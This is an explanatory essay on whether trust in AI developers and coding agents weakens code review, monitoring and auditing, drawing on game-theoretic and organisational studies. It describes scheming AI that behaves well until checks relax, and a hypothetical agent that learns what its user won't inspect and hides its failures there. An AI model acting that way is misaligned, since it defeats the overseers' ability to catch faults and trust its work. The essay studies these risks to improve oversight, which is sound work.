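# Whether trust in AI developers and deployed agents weakens monitoring and auditing

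## What trust, monitoring and auditing mean, and why AI raises the question

Several groups check AI developers and the agents that developers and their customers deploy. Colleagues read each other's code, users approve an agent's steps, outside evaluators test models, and regulators ask for records. Each of them also trusts the party they check to some degree. Trust saves effort, since nobody can verify everything, but it may do so by reducing the checks that would reveal a mistake or a breach. Researchers have studied that possibility in work teams and cockpits for decades, and it now arises with AI agents too.

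Suppose an engineer works at a developer, a company that builds and trains AI models. She uses a coding agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as editing files and running tests, with little human input between steps. She has merged the agent's changes into the company's code a hundred times without trouble. The next change is four hundred lines long, passes all the tests and has a tidy summary at the top. She must decide whether to spend an hour reading it properly.

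Her hundred clean merges are weaker evidence than they feel. If one change in thirty had a serious fault, a run of a hundred clean merges would happen only about 3% of the time, so she can more or less rule out that rate. But if the rate were one in a hundred, such a run would happen about 37% of the time, so her record is little evidence against it. Both figures assume that she would have noticed a fault. A bad change that nobody caught looks like a clean merge, and the less she reads, the more of those her record may contain.

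### Trust and trustworthiness

Most organisational research starts from the definition of trust in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do a particular thing that matters to the first, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Vulnerability means that the trusting party has something to lose, as the engineer does if a faulty change ruins a week of model training. Willingness is a state of mind, so she might merge a change unread out of trust, or only because she is late for a meeting.

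The definition's closing clause about monitoring matters most here because it separates trust from checking. The engineer can read the change and still trust the agent, and whether trust reduces checking remains a question for evidence. Other definitions come close to settling that question in advance. The formal model in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats trust as reduced monitoring, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* suggests that, perhaps past some threshold, the more we monitor and constrain people, the less we trust them. Researchers who measure trust by counting checks cannot use that measure to test whether trust reduces checking.

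Trustworthiness is how far the trusted party actually deserves the expectation. Mayer and colleagues divide perceived trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person accepts). Ability is specific to a domain. A colleague who writes excellent training code but is careless with passwords deserves trust with the code and needs supervision when handling passwords. Philosophers often make the same point by treating trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X.

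Accounts of trust differ on whether it can apply to software. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition to parties that people perceive as acting with volition, and some philosophers hold that trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance on something like an alarm clock can only be disappointed. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines, uses a wider definition that covers both people and machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. For automation, it replaces benevolence and integrity as the things to judge with what the system is for, how it works and how well it has performed. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) draws on both accounts for coding agents, and adds that trust in such an agent depends on who relies on it, under what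 conditions, and how much harm a failure would do. The philosophical dispute seems to matter little for the study of checking, because an engineer who leaves a change unread is exposed to its faults whether or not software can betray her.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the trusted party is at the task. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do and distrust when trust falls short. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that might have helped them. Calibration should also be specific to each task, so the engineer might rightly trust her agent to rename variables but not to edit the code that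 handles logins.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) sets out a stricter condition from the automation literature, under which trust is calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If an engineer trusts a reliable agent because its summaries are well written, her trust is correct only by luck, and it will not fall if the agent becomes less reliable. The same paper notes that researchers tend to measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions. But in Lee and See's terms trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and workload, self-confidence or a lack of time can lead people to rely on a system more or less than they trust it.

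### Monitoring, sanctioning, auditing and cohesion

Monitoring means looking at another party's work while it happens or soon after. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes several forms for coding agents: approving risky actions before the agent takes them, comparing the result with the requirements, reading the diff (the line-by-line record of what changed) and logging the agent's actions. Developers also restrict what an agent can access, which is a different kind of safeguard because it limits the damage the agent can do and so leaves less to look for. Peer monitoring is monitoring by colleagues of equal standing, as when one engineer reviews another's code.

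Sanctioning means penalising a party for a breach. For example, a manager might remove an engineer's access to the company's models after she copied them to a private laptop. Sanctioning an agent means withdrawing its permissions, undoing its work or shutting it down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists much the same powers but classes them as recovery, which seems right because they contain damage, whereas a person may behave well because she expects the penalty. The prospect of punishment also makes good behaviour poor evidence of trust. Mayer and colleagues note that an employee may cooperate with a colleague she does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her.

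An audit is a more formal, structured examination by someone outside the work, against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported judgement. The European Union Agency for Railways, following the style of the international quality standards, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering evidence and judging how far the criteria are met. Auditors must not be responsible for what they examine, although they may work for the same organisation. Auditing has a settled literature, including ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), now in its fourth edition. An evaluator who compares a developer's safety tests with the tests it had publicly promised, and publishes the result, is auditing, while the engineer who reads change 101 is monitoring.

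Cohesion is how closely a group's members are tied to one another by liking, contact or shared identity. Eight engineers who joined in the same month and eat lunch together every day form a cohesive team, but each may still think that one of the others writes bad code. Trust is different because one party trusts another with a particular task, so a study of cohesion is at best indirect evidence about trust.

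### Four relationships

Statements about "trust in AI" conflate at least four relationships, which differ in who checks whom and what the checker can do about a breach.

Colleagues at an AI developer trust one another. An engineer and her teammates review each other's code changes, and a security team may check who opened which files. They are all insiders, meaning people with authorised access to the developer's systems. An insider who breaches that trust can have a code change rejected, lose access or lose their job. Mayer and colleagues designed their model of trust for this kind of relationship, between two specific parties in an organisation.

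Staff and users trust agents. An engineer checks the agent in some cases, but at a deployer, an organisation that puts an AI system to work, the checker may be an office employee who knows much less about the system than an engineer does. Some tools also offer auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking the user before each step. A user who switches it on gives up one chance to check the agent. The available sanctions are revoking the agent's permissions, undoing its actions and shutting it down.

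Outside evaluators are organisations independent of the developer that test its models or examine its safety practices. They rely largely on material the developer provides. An evaluator may have to take the developer's word, for example, that the model it tests is the one customers will get. If it finds a breach, it can publish the finding, refuse to vouch for the model or end the arrangement, but it usually cannot impose fines or block a release.

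The public trusts AI developers but has very few ways to check them. A customer cannot read a company's security logs, so regulators, courts, journalists and evaluators do the checking on the public's behalf. The available sanctions are lost business, lawsuits, fines and new laws.

Each relationship partly depends on another. The public may rely on an evaluator's report, the evaluator on the developer's records of code review, and those records on what the engineer did with change 101. If she approved it unread, the record still shows an approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise observes that a diff that is easy to approve can look much like one that somebody has verified. But findings about one relationship do not automatically apply to another. Engineers may trust each other completely at a company that the public distrusts, and how people treat a colleague's code may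 be a poor guide to how they treat an agent's.

### Why agents make the question harder

A conventional program does a limited set of things, and its makers can test many of them before release. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that such testing is inadequate for agents. They are built to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions they might take, and testing long sequences takes far more resources than testing single answers. Some of their mistakes are hard or impossible to reverse, and reading the final output does not reliably catch them. The paper concludes that people must supervise agents while they run, a kind of checking that trust might weaken.

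Much of an agent's value is that people don't have to supervise every step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that stepwise oversight interrupts long tasks and can turn automation into a stream of approval prompts. It argues that the work of verification is moved rather than eliminated. Someone has to set the agent's authority beforehand, the system has to keep enough evidence while it runs, and someone has to validate the result and repair any damage afterwards. Meanwhile, the user often sees a short summary of a long series of steps, which can hide the step that mattered.

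The volume of code that agents produce also makes review harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a developer can get more code by running more agents, but that this doesn't increase its capacity to review that code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same worry among practitioners, who see a growing gap between the effort of producing a change and the effort of reviewing one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also cautions that nearly all the empirical evidence on oversight it draws on predates agents that work for long stretches. It adds that people often assume, with little testing, that findings about reviewing an AI's suggestions also apply to reviewing its actions.

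### Less checking and too little checking

An engineer who reads less of an agent's changes as her trust in it grows is making a mistake only if she reads less than the risk warrants. If the agent is as reliable as she thinks and a change is easy to undo, she may have better uses for her time, and a rule that made her read everything would waste it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the trade-off into a formula. Let *a* be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Errors spread when later actions build on earlier unreviewed ones, and β measures how strongly. The expected cost per action is then

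T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

If errors do not spread (β = 0), the lowest-cost policy is to review everything when the harm per action, *h*, exceeds the review cost, *c*, and nothing when it is smaller. If errors do spread, the lowest-cost share of unreviewed actions is a* = (c − h) / (2βh), as long as that lies between 0 and 1. People should still review everything when *h* exceeds *c*, and the lowest-cost policy is no review at all when *h* is below c / (1 + 2β). For a low-stakes agent, with *h* at about a third of *c*, the book puts a* at 0.78, so people review roughly a fifth of the actions. When *h* is 0.8 of *c*, a* falls to 0.08.

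Trust enters the model through *h*, the expected harm, which a reviewer has to estimate because nobody observes it directly. Setting β at 1.5 and reading "a third" as 0.3 reproduces the book's figures and lets us calculate the effect of a bad estimate. A reviewer who mistakes the medium-stakes agent for the low-stakes one leaves 78% of its actions unreviewed instead of 8%, which raises the total cost to about 1.6 times the minimum. Treating the low-stakes agent as the medium-stakes one raises it to about 1.3 times the minimum. Overtrust and distrust therefore both increase the total cost, and overtrust is worse in this example.

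The formula is crude because it assumes that review catches every fault, though a skim will miss some, and that every action has the same expected harm, though a reviewer can often tell a spelling fix from a change to the payments system. *When Agents Act Unwatched* therefore recommends focusing attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where people other than the user could be affected. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to the systems it classes as high-risk. Oversight measures "shall be commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*.

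A fall in monitoring is not by itself evidence of harm. Showing harm requires either a standard for how much checking the situation called for or a count of what the checkers missed. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides a standard for people in a flight simulator with one automated task. It calculates the best pattern of looking at each task and scores people's behavior by the penalty it incurs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests counting misses by inserting known-bad outputs among those awaiting approval and recording how many the human overseers catch. A developer that did this could learn whether its engineers' lighter reading was letting faults through, which it could not learn by counting the hours they spent reading.

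### Three views of what trust does

One view is that trust replaces checking. The engineer would then rely on the hundred clean merges instead of reading the next change, much as Mayer and colleagues expected trust to replace supervision in self-directed teams, where direct observation is impractical. A second view is that trust supports checking, because people open their work to inspection and report errors more readily when they expect fair treatment. An engineer who trusts her team may then both ask for more review and give more. A third view is that trust explains rather little, and that pay, access and workload matter more. The engineer would then read change 101 if her job rewards careful reading, she can see what the agent did, and she has the time.

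## The view that trust replaces checking

On this view, the purpose of trust is to save the time that checking takes. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann gave the idea a classic form in *Trust and Power* (1979). *Disentangling trust from cooperation* summarises him as saying that people use trust to avoid working out how likely every possible outcome of an interaction is. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, analysed e-trust, or trust in digital settings, without appeal to psychology. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* takes from her the principle that more trust means less effort spent supervising the trusted party.

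In an example from Taddeo, Alice tells Bob that the grocery store down the road is closed for the day. Bob trusts her, so he starts looking for another shop instead of walking over to check. Trust changes this ordinary exchange of information because Bob acts on what Alice says without verifying it. Donati (2024), in *Human-AI interactions*, quotes a later passage in which Taddeo describes trusting digital technologies as "delegating and refraining from supervision".

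Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who wrote a book-length theory of trust covering both people and software, go further and hold that trust in the strict sense is antagonistic to monitoring. By monitoring, they mean any action aimed at checking whether another action succeeded. On this view, an engineer who still reads every line of her coding agent's changes does not trust it in the strict sense, however highly she thinks of it.

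Bob can trust Alice without being careless. If she is right, he saves a walk and loses nothing. His trust becomes a concern for oversight when she might be mistaken or might have a reason to keep him away from the shop.

### A model of trust as reduced monitoring

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* models the idea as a game that a computer can run many times. Because the paper's definition of trust includes reduced monitoring, the game can only show when checking less is beneficial and how it affects cooperation.

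Two players play 50 rounds on average, each choosing in every round to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S. When T is above 1 and S is below 0, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting is always the better choice in a single round.

In most models of repeated games, players can see each other's actions without losing any payoff. Here, checking what the other player did lowers a player's payoff by ε. For instance, a buyer who receives branded goods does not know whether they are genuine until she spends time examining them.

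Some players always cooperate and others always defect, and neither kind ever pays ε. Players of tit-for-tat cooperate first and then copy the partner's last move, so they pay ε in every round. The paper adds two strategies that involve trust:

- Trust-based cooperators begin with tit-for-tat and keep count. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the defections by a threshold, θ, they cooperate without looking in most rounds and check only with probability p. If a check reveals a defection, they return to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.
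- Trust-based defectors cooperate until they reach the same threshold and then defect every time.

In the main runs, θ is 3, p is 0.25 and ε is 0.25. A trust-based cooperator therefore watches closely for about three rounds and then checks one round in four. The engineer from the opening example follows a similar rule, with a much higher θ, if she reads her agent's first hundred changes and then samples the rest.

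The paper places these strategies in a simulated population of 100 players, who tend to copy others with higher scores and very occasionally try something new. It then calculates the share of time the population spends on each strategy. A strategy does well by earning more than its rivals, so players don't need to work out which one is best.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* compares the threat of trust-based defection with scheming, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals during training and pursues other goals once they stop watching closely. The comparison is imperfect because a trust-based defector in the model knows exactly when its partner starts checking less. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), who introduced the trusting strategy and trust-based defection in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, call this exact knowledge the worst case for the truster.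 They point out that a real exploiter might have to spend resources on learning the threshold at which the truster checks less, and that the truster should avoid revealing it.

### Where checking less raised cooperation

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* found that adding the two trust-based strategies to the Prisoner's Dilemma raised cooperation at every monitoring cost it tested. Tit-for-tat protects its players against defectors, but they incur the monitoring cost, ε, in every round. As ε rises, they earn less and become rarer, and players who always defect replace them. Trust-based cooperators get most of the same protection while incurring only a fraction of the monitoring cost. They were the most common type at intermediate monitoring costs, even though players who exploited them could also arise in the population.

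The benefit of trust-based strategies depends on how tempting it is to defect. In a Stag Hunt, where the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, these strategies were fairly common but hardly raised cooperation. Tit-for-tat players helped cooperation get started, and players who always cooperated then did well without giving up any payoff to check on others.

The case for trust is stronger when players make mistakes. The paper also covers games in which players sometimes did the opposite of what they intended. When two players use tit-for-tat, one slip sets off repeated retaliation. A trust-based cooperator often misses the slip because she isn't checking, so both players keep cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust increased cooperation most when players slipped in about 2% to 3% of moves. Trust also helped in the Stag Hunt, where it had not helped without mistakes. Error rates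 of up to 10% did not reduce the benefit in any of the games.

This result supports leaving code unread less than it appears to. The benefit comes from not retaliating, and players in the model can avoid retaliating only by not seeing the slip. An engineer can read a faulty change and fix it without retaliating. The victim of a slip in the model also loses only one round's payoff, whereas a fault that an engineer overlooks stays in the code and may keep causing damage.

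A little evidence suggests that people behave like the trusting strategy. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* cites an experiment by Goeschl and Jarke (2017) in which players in an investment game could pay to learn what their partner had done. Investors checked less when checking cost something, and less in later rounds.

### What a bad partner can do before a check

An example with invented figures, rather than ones from the paper's simulations, gives a sense of the sums involved. Its formula is part of the paper's payoff for a trust-based cooperator who meets a trust-based defector.

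The engineer has come to trust her agent and has n changes still to merge. She reads each one with probability p. Suppose that every change from now on contains a fault, which she would spot if she read it, and that she stops using the agent as soon as she finds one. The first bad change is certain to arrive. A second arrives only if she left the first unread, which has probability 1 − p, and a third only if she left both unread. The expected number of bad changes, including the one she catches, is

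1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p

Let n be 40 and let the effort of reading one change be 0.1. If the agent is honest, reading only a tenth of its changes saves her 0.9 × 0.1 × 40 = 3.6 in effort. If it has gone bad, she merges about 9.9 faulty changes instead of one. The last two columns below give the probability of a bad agent at which the expected loss equals the expected saving. Above that probability, she does better to read everything.

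| Share of changes she reads | Expected bad changes | Chance she reads none of the 40 | Saving if the agent is honest | Break-even chance, harm of 1 per bad change | Break-even chance, harm of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 25% | 4.0 | 0.001% | 3.0 | 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 1.5% | 3.6 | 29% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 27.7 | 45% | 3.9 | 13% | 0.15% |

(The table leaves out the cost of reading a bad agent's changes, which averages at most 0.1 in every row.)

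Reading 2% of changes instead of 10% saves the engineer little time, because she had already stopped reading most of them, but it nearly triples the number of bad changes she should expect. The last few checks are therefore worth much more than the first ones she dropped, and someone who stops checking altogether loses the last few too.

The amount of harm a bad change would do matters even more. At a harm of 1 per bad change, reading a tenth of changes is sensible unless she thinks there is more than a 29% chance that the agent has gone bad, and she is unlikely to think that of an agent she trusts. At a harm of 100, reading only a tenth is a mistake once the chance passes 0.4%, and a hundred clean merges are too few to show that the chance is that low. If she puts the chance at 1%, the policy that minimizes her expected losses is to read about 3% of changes when the harm is 1 and about half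 when it is 100.

All of this applies even if the agent isn't scheming. She faces the same calculation if, the week after she stops reading, the vendor ships an update that makes the agent worse at her kind of work.

### Why nobody proposes a check

Checking takes effort, and proposing it can also seem like an accusation. Suppose an engineer on a close team of eight proposes that two people approve every change to the login code. Her teammates may wonder whom she suspects. If they believe that only a suspicious person would propose a check, anyone without suspicions keeps quiet to avoid seeming to accuse someone. Only suspicious people then propose checks, so the belief stays accurate. On a team where people are openly wary of one another, the same proposal would surprise nobody.

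Trust could reduce checking in this way even if a check takes two minutes and every member would privately welcome it. In the example above, suppose the awkwardness of each check also placed a burden on the engineer four times as great as the reading. Her break-even chance for reading a tenth of the changes, at a harm of 1, would rise from 29% to 67%. She would leave most of the work unread even when she thought something was probably wrong. She also bears all of the awkwardness, while the whole team shares the damage from a fault.

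The formal models leave out the fear of giving offence by checking, because their players respond to what a partner does and never to being watched. Claus Langfred found that self-managing teams with more trust monitored less. That fear could explain his finding, but so could a wish to save effort. Comparing checks that people must request with checks that a rule requires could help separate the two explanations. If a rule requires a second reader for everyone's login changes, asking for one doesn't imply distrust of anyone, so fear of giving offence should no longer reduce checking. The wish to save effort would remain, and the second reader could still skim.

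The fear of giving offense by checking should mostly disappear with agents, because asking for a coding agent's logs doesn't insult it. That fear could return when a colleague built or vouched for the agent, or when an outside evaluator has to ask a friendly developer for raw records instead of a summary.

### Agents and the people who supervise them

In the models, the person who checks is equally good at it in round 1 and round 50. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues instead that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. It builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise, and the less ready they are to step in on the rare occasions when they have to.

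Users must supervise an agent while doing their own work. The agent keeps asking for permission, and after a while they approve its requests without paying much attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. The paper also reports that experienced developers take shortcuts, assuming that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because users write less code themselves, they gradually become worse at judging the agent's code.

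A user who treats an agent's plan as a faithful guide to its actions is trusting the agent, but one who clicks "approve" on the fortieth request because she is tired may have no confidence in it at all. A change in trust would therefore affect how much users rely on the plan, but not whether they approve requests out of fatigue.

Either way, the outcome in the example gets worse. If the engineer reads a tenth of the changes but now misses half the faults in what she reads, her effective checking rate is 5%, and the expected number of bad changes rises from 9.9 to about 17.4. ε also rises as reading gets harder for her, which gives her a reason to read even less.

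The paper also describes a possible feedback loop through training, which it presents as a risk rather than an observed effect. Developers often use approvals and similar user signals as evidence that an agent did well. If users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training on those approvals rewards confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which in turn make careless approval more likely. An agent that could predict what its user won't inspect could put its failures there. It would resemble the trust-based defector, except that it would have learned the user's threshold from the user's approvals.

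The paper replies to three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper answers that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. Another is that better explanations and logs will fix the problem. The paper accepts that they help, but argues that reading them takes attention from the same tired user.

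The last objection is that better-aligned agents will need less oversight. This objection matters most for the view that trust replaces checking, since nobody should want to check a reliable agent heavily. The paper argues that such reliability is still an assumption about the future, and that training on users' preferences cannot produce it if those users have stopped checking. That seems right, but developers might still establish reliability by other means, such as tests whose answers they already know.

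It is a position paper, and it offers little evidence that using agents erodes people's skills. Much of its evidence on lost skill comes from self-reports and from research on other uses of AI, including an early study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The irony of automation has a longer research record than the claim that agents are already eroding their supervisors' skills.

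The engineer's saving may also be smaller than it looks. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that verification work only moves elsewhere, which it calls the reduced-supervision paradox. If that is right, the 3.6 in the example is partly a transfer of work, and it may be a loss if the transferred work exceeds what the engineer saved or if nobody does it.

To see how well public descriptions of agents cover that work, the paper examined 63 of them: 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical manuals and governance frameworks. The descriptions usually made it easy to find what an agent can do. Forty clearly described the tools it acts through, and 37 clearly described records of its actions. Only 6 clearly placed a check before a consequential action, 4 clearly described a validator independent of the agent, and 2 clearly explained how to undo or repair an action. One explained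 how an affected person could challenge what the agent had done. Most of the others mentioned such controls without saying when they applied or how they worked.

These counts are weak evidence of how often the controls exist. The researchers picked detailed sources, one person did the main coding, and a company may have safeguards that it doesn't publish. But someone who trusts an agent because "there are guardrails" would often struggle to find out from public documents what those guardrails are.

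The paper's account of a code change shows how the displaced checks can fail. The agent edits files, runs the repository's tests and interprets the failures itself, so its checks depend on the same environment as its work. A person reviews the result before the merge, which is soon enough if merging is the risky step, but too late if the tests have already called an outside service or a command has exposed a password. Reverting the merge restores the files but does not recall copies of a public release.

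### When less checking does harm

The models support the first half of the view well. It can be sensible to check a partner only occasionally after watching them behave well, and a population of people who do this may cooperate more than one that checks everything. The claim that trust weakens oversight therefore also requires either that the remaining checks are too few for the stakes or that people have misjudged the party they trust.

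Han and colleagues multiplied the payoffs in their game by a factor representing its importance and kept the cost of monitoring fixed. In relationships of about 20 rounds, trust-based cooperators did best at medium importance. When the factor reached 1,000, they almost vanished and trust-based defectors took over, because a single betrayal was worth more than the rounds of cooperation that would have followed. Trust-based cooperators returned when relationships were longer.

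Han and colleagues also varied how often trust-based cooperators checked once they trusted a partner, and a middle rate usually worked best. The trust-based strategies lowered cooperation when checks were easy but trusting players rarely made them, because defectors then exploited those players. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* found a similar limit. Cutting the checking rate from 25% to 4% raised cooperation in the more forgiving games but lowered it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

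One person's trust can also harm other people, and a calculation about a single engineer leaves that harm out. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to users and AI developers. In its model, a developer earns 4 in each round that a user adopts its system. Making the system safe costs 0.5, and selling an unsafe one brings a penalty, set at 0.1 in several runs. If users adopt without ever checking, the developer earns 3.5 a round from a safe system and 3.9 from an unsafe one. If users check and leave after one bad round, an unsafe system earns 3.9 only once, an average of 0.39 a round over ten rounds. Each user who stops checking therefore makes it a little more profitable to sell unsafe systems, including to other users.

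With the small penalty, the outcome depended on the cost of checking. When the cost was low, developers settled on safe systems. At a cost of 0.5 per check, behavior cycled. Users checked less once systems were safe, developers then began making unsafe ones, and users who checked more became common again. At a cost of 1, users first stopped checking and then stopped using AI, while developers kept making unsafe systems.

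Bashir and colleagues conclude that neither regulation alone nor blind trust is enough, but their equations support regulation more strongly than that. Once the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, safe systems that everyone uses and nobody checks are a stable outcome, although a population that starts out avoiding unsafe AI may never reach it. However, the penalty falls on unsafe developers whether or not users check, so the model assumes that some authority already knows which systems are unsafe, which itself requires checking. Developers in the model are also either always safe or always unsafe. Because none of them behaves well only until users relax their monitoring, the model overstates how much a user is protected by checking the first few rounds.

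A difficulty with the premise about misjudgement is that people learn whether their trust is warranted partly by checking. An engineer who reads 2% of her agent's changes has a 45% chance of reading none of the next 40. If the agent gets worse during those changes, she may see no evidence of it. Even a little continued checking keeps her estimate based on the agent's current behaviour.

People can also trust an agent highly and still check it often, more easily than Castelfranchi and Falcone's strict sense of "trust" allows. In the example, an engineer who is 99% sure of her agent should still read about half of its changes when a bad one would cause a loss of 100. The view that trust replaces checking therefore predicts harm only for people who base how much they read on a clean record and give too little weight to the damage a fault would do. Only data on real teams and users of agents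 can show how common this is.

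## The views that trust supports checking, or matters less than pay, access and workload

Trust may support checking because a checker at work often depends on what the other person is willing to disclose. An engineer who realises that her change last week exposed a password can tell the security team, or say nothing and hope nobody reads that file. Telling them could save days of searching, and she is more likely to do so if she expects fair treatment. The models where trust replaces checking leave out this dependence, because in them a player who checks always learns what the partner did.

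### Why people admit mistakes

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson compared drug errors, such as wrong doses, in eight hospital units. Surprisingly, well-led units with good working relationships had more detected errors. Edmondson argued that nurses in those units felt able to report and discuss mistakes, while nurses elsewhere kept quiet because they expected blame.

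Eight units are a small sample, and a count of detected errors alone cannot show whether a unit made more errors or hid fewer. But an observer who did not know the counts also judged the units with more detected errors to be more open, which favours Edmondson's explanation. Fault counts in code review are ambiguous in the same way. If a team's reviewers record half as many faults this quarter, the code may have improved, or the engineers may have stopped pointing out the lines they were unsure about.

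People can trust those who judge their work, as a nurse does when she reports her own mistake, or those whose work they are supposed to judge, as an engineer does when she merges an agent's change unread. Both kinds of trust can exist on one team and have opposite effects on checking. Engineers who trust their reviewer may show her more of their mistakes, while the reviewer, who trusts them too, reads less of their code. A survey that gives the whole team a single trust score would mix the two effects. This may partly explain why Langfred found less monitoring in more trusting teams and Bart de Jong and Tom Elfring found more.

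### What controls do to effort and trust

Some researchers go further and argue that imposed controls can make behaviour worse. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had one participant choose how much of a sum to give another, who received double that amount. The recipient could first force the giver to hand over a small minimum. When the minimum was low, givers handed over less on average than when they were left free to choose, even though a selfish giver would hand over nothing without a minimum. Many givers took it as a sign of distrust. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment several times and mostly found a smaller effect, so its size is in doubt. A forced minimum also differs from a check such as code review, which does not take any choice away from the engineer.

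Penalties may also change what people believe about each other. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, studied social dilemmas, in which each member of a group gains by holding back but everyone does better if all contribute. In three experiments, participants who had experienced a penalty for holding back trusted their fellow members less than those who had not. The penalty also reduced cooperation in groups that started with high trust. The proposed explanation is that a penalty makes people think that others cooperate only out of self-interest.

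If this holds in workplaces, a developer that fined engineers for careless reviews and later dropped the fines might find its teams less trusting than before. The risk would be greatest on teams that already worked well together.

A 1958 experiment, described in *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018), found something similar for monitoring. Participants supervised two fictitious subordinates who did similar work, and they placed less trust in the one they had monitored more closely.

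But Schweitzer and colleagues found in experiments that monitoring could build trust, and that much of this trust was mistaken. In one experiment, 42 pairs played about 20 rounds each. In every round, a sender could keep 6 Singapore dollars or pass them to a partner. If the sender passed the money, it tripled to 18 dollars, and the partner could split it evenly or keep it all. The sender saw the partner's choice during the game only in monitored rounds, about 40% of the total, and both players knew in advance which rounds those were.

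Partners split the money in over 80% of monitored rounds but in only 23% of unmonitored rounds. Passing money pays only if the partner splits it at least two-thirds of the time. Senders still passed it in over half of the unmonitored rounds and lost about 3 dollars for every 6 they passed.

The senders had learned from a biased sample. Each time they saw their partner split the money in a monitored round, they became about 4 percentage points more likely to pass money in an unmonitored one. Senders who were paid to predict their partner's choice were wrong in 45% of unmonitored rounds, and 83% of those errors were too optimistic. In another experiment, some senders could also see how partners in other pairs behaved, with and without monitoring. They still passed money in about half of the unmonitored rounds and lost money by doing so.

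An engineer makes the same mistake if she judges a colleague only by the changes he knew she would read. She would get a fairer sample by keeping the timing of her checks secret. In another of the experiments, partners cooperated more often when they did not know which rounds the sender would see. When the chance of monitoring was 40%, they cooperated in 71% of rounds, compared with 61% for partners who knew. When the chance was 80%, the figures were 83% and 75%.

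### An experiment that varied trust and enforcement separately

Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, asked whether trust matters more when agreements are hard or easy to enforce. Their 629 participants, mostly students in Zurich, traded in markets of seven employers and ten workers, usually for 15 periods.

In each period, an employer offered a wage and asked for a level of effort from 1 to 9. A worker who accepted the offer could then choose any level, regardless of the request. The employer saw only whether the work was worth 100 points or 10. Each unit of effort raised the chance of 100 by ten percentage points and cost the worker less than it was worth to the employer. Under the paper's payoff formula, a match produced expected gains of 71 points at full effort and 14 at the minimum.

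The researchers changed employers' trust by showing them real results from an earlier experiment. Some saw a session in which workers had repaid high wages with high effort, and others saw one in which workers had given little effort whatever the wage. The employers' own workers saw neither session. Trust in this experiment means a belief that others are trustworthy, which is narrower than Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable.

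The researchers also varied how well employers could enforce an agreement. The table gives the average effort that workers supplied.

| Enforcement | What employers could do | Effort, low trust | Effort, high trust | Did the difference last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Promise any wage and pay less; could not recognise workers from earlier periods | 2.5 | 2.6 | There was none |
| Medium | Had to pay the promised wage; still could not recognise workers | 2.3 | 3.7 | It faded |
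| Strong | Had to pay the promised wage; could recognise workers and use their own records of past results | 3.3 | 5.5 | Yes, until the last few periods |

Trust therefore made the most difference where enforcement was strong. Better enforcement also did much more for trusting employers than for distrustful ones.

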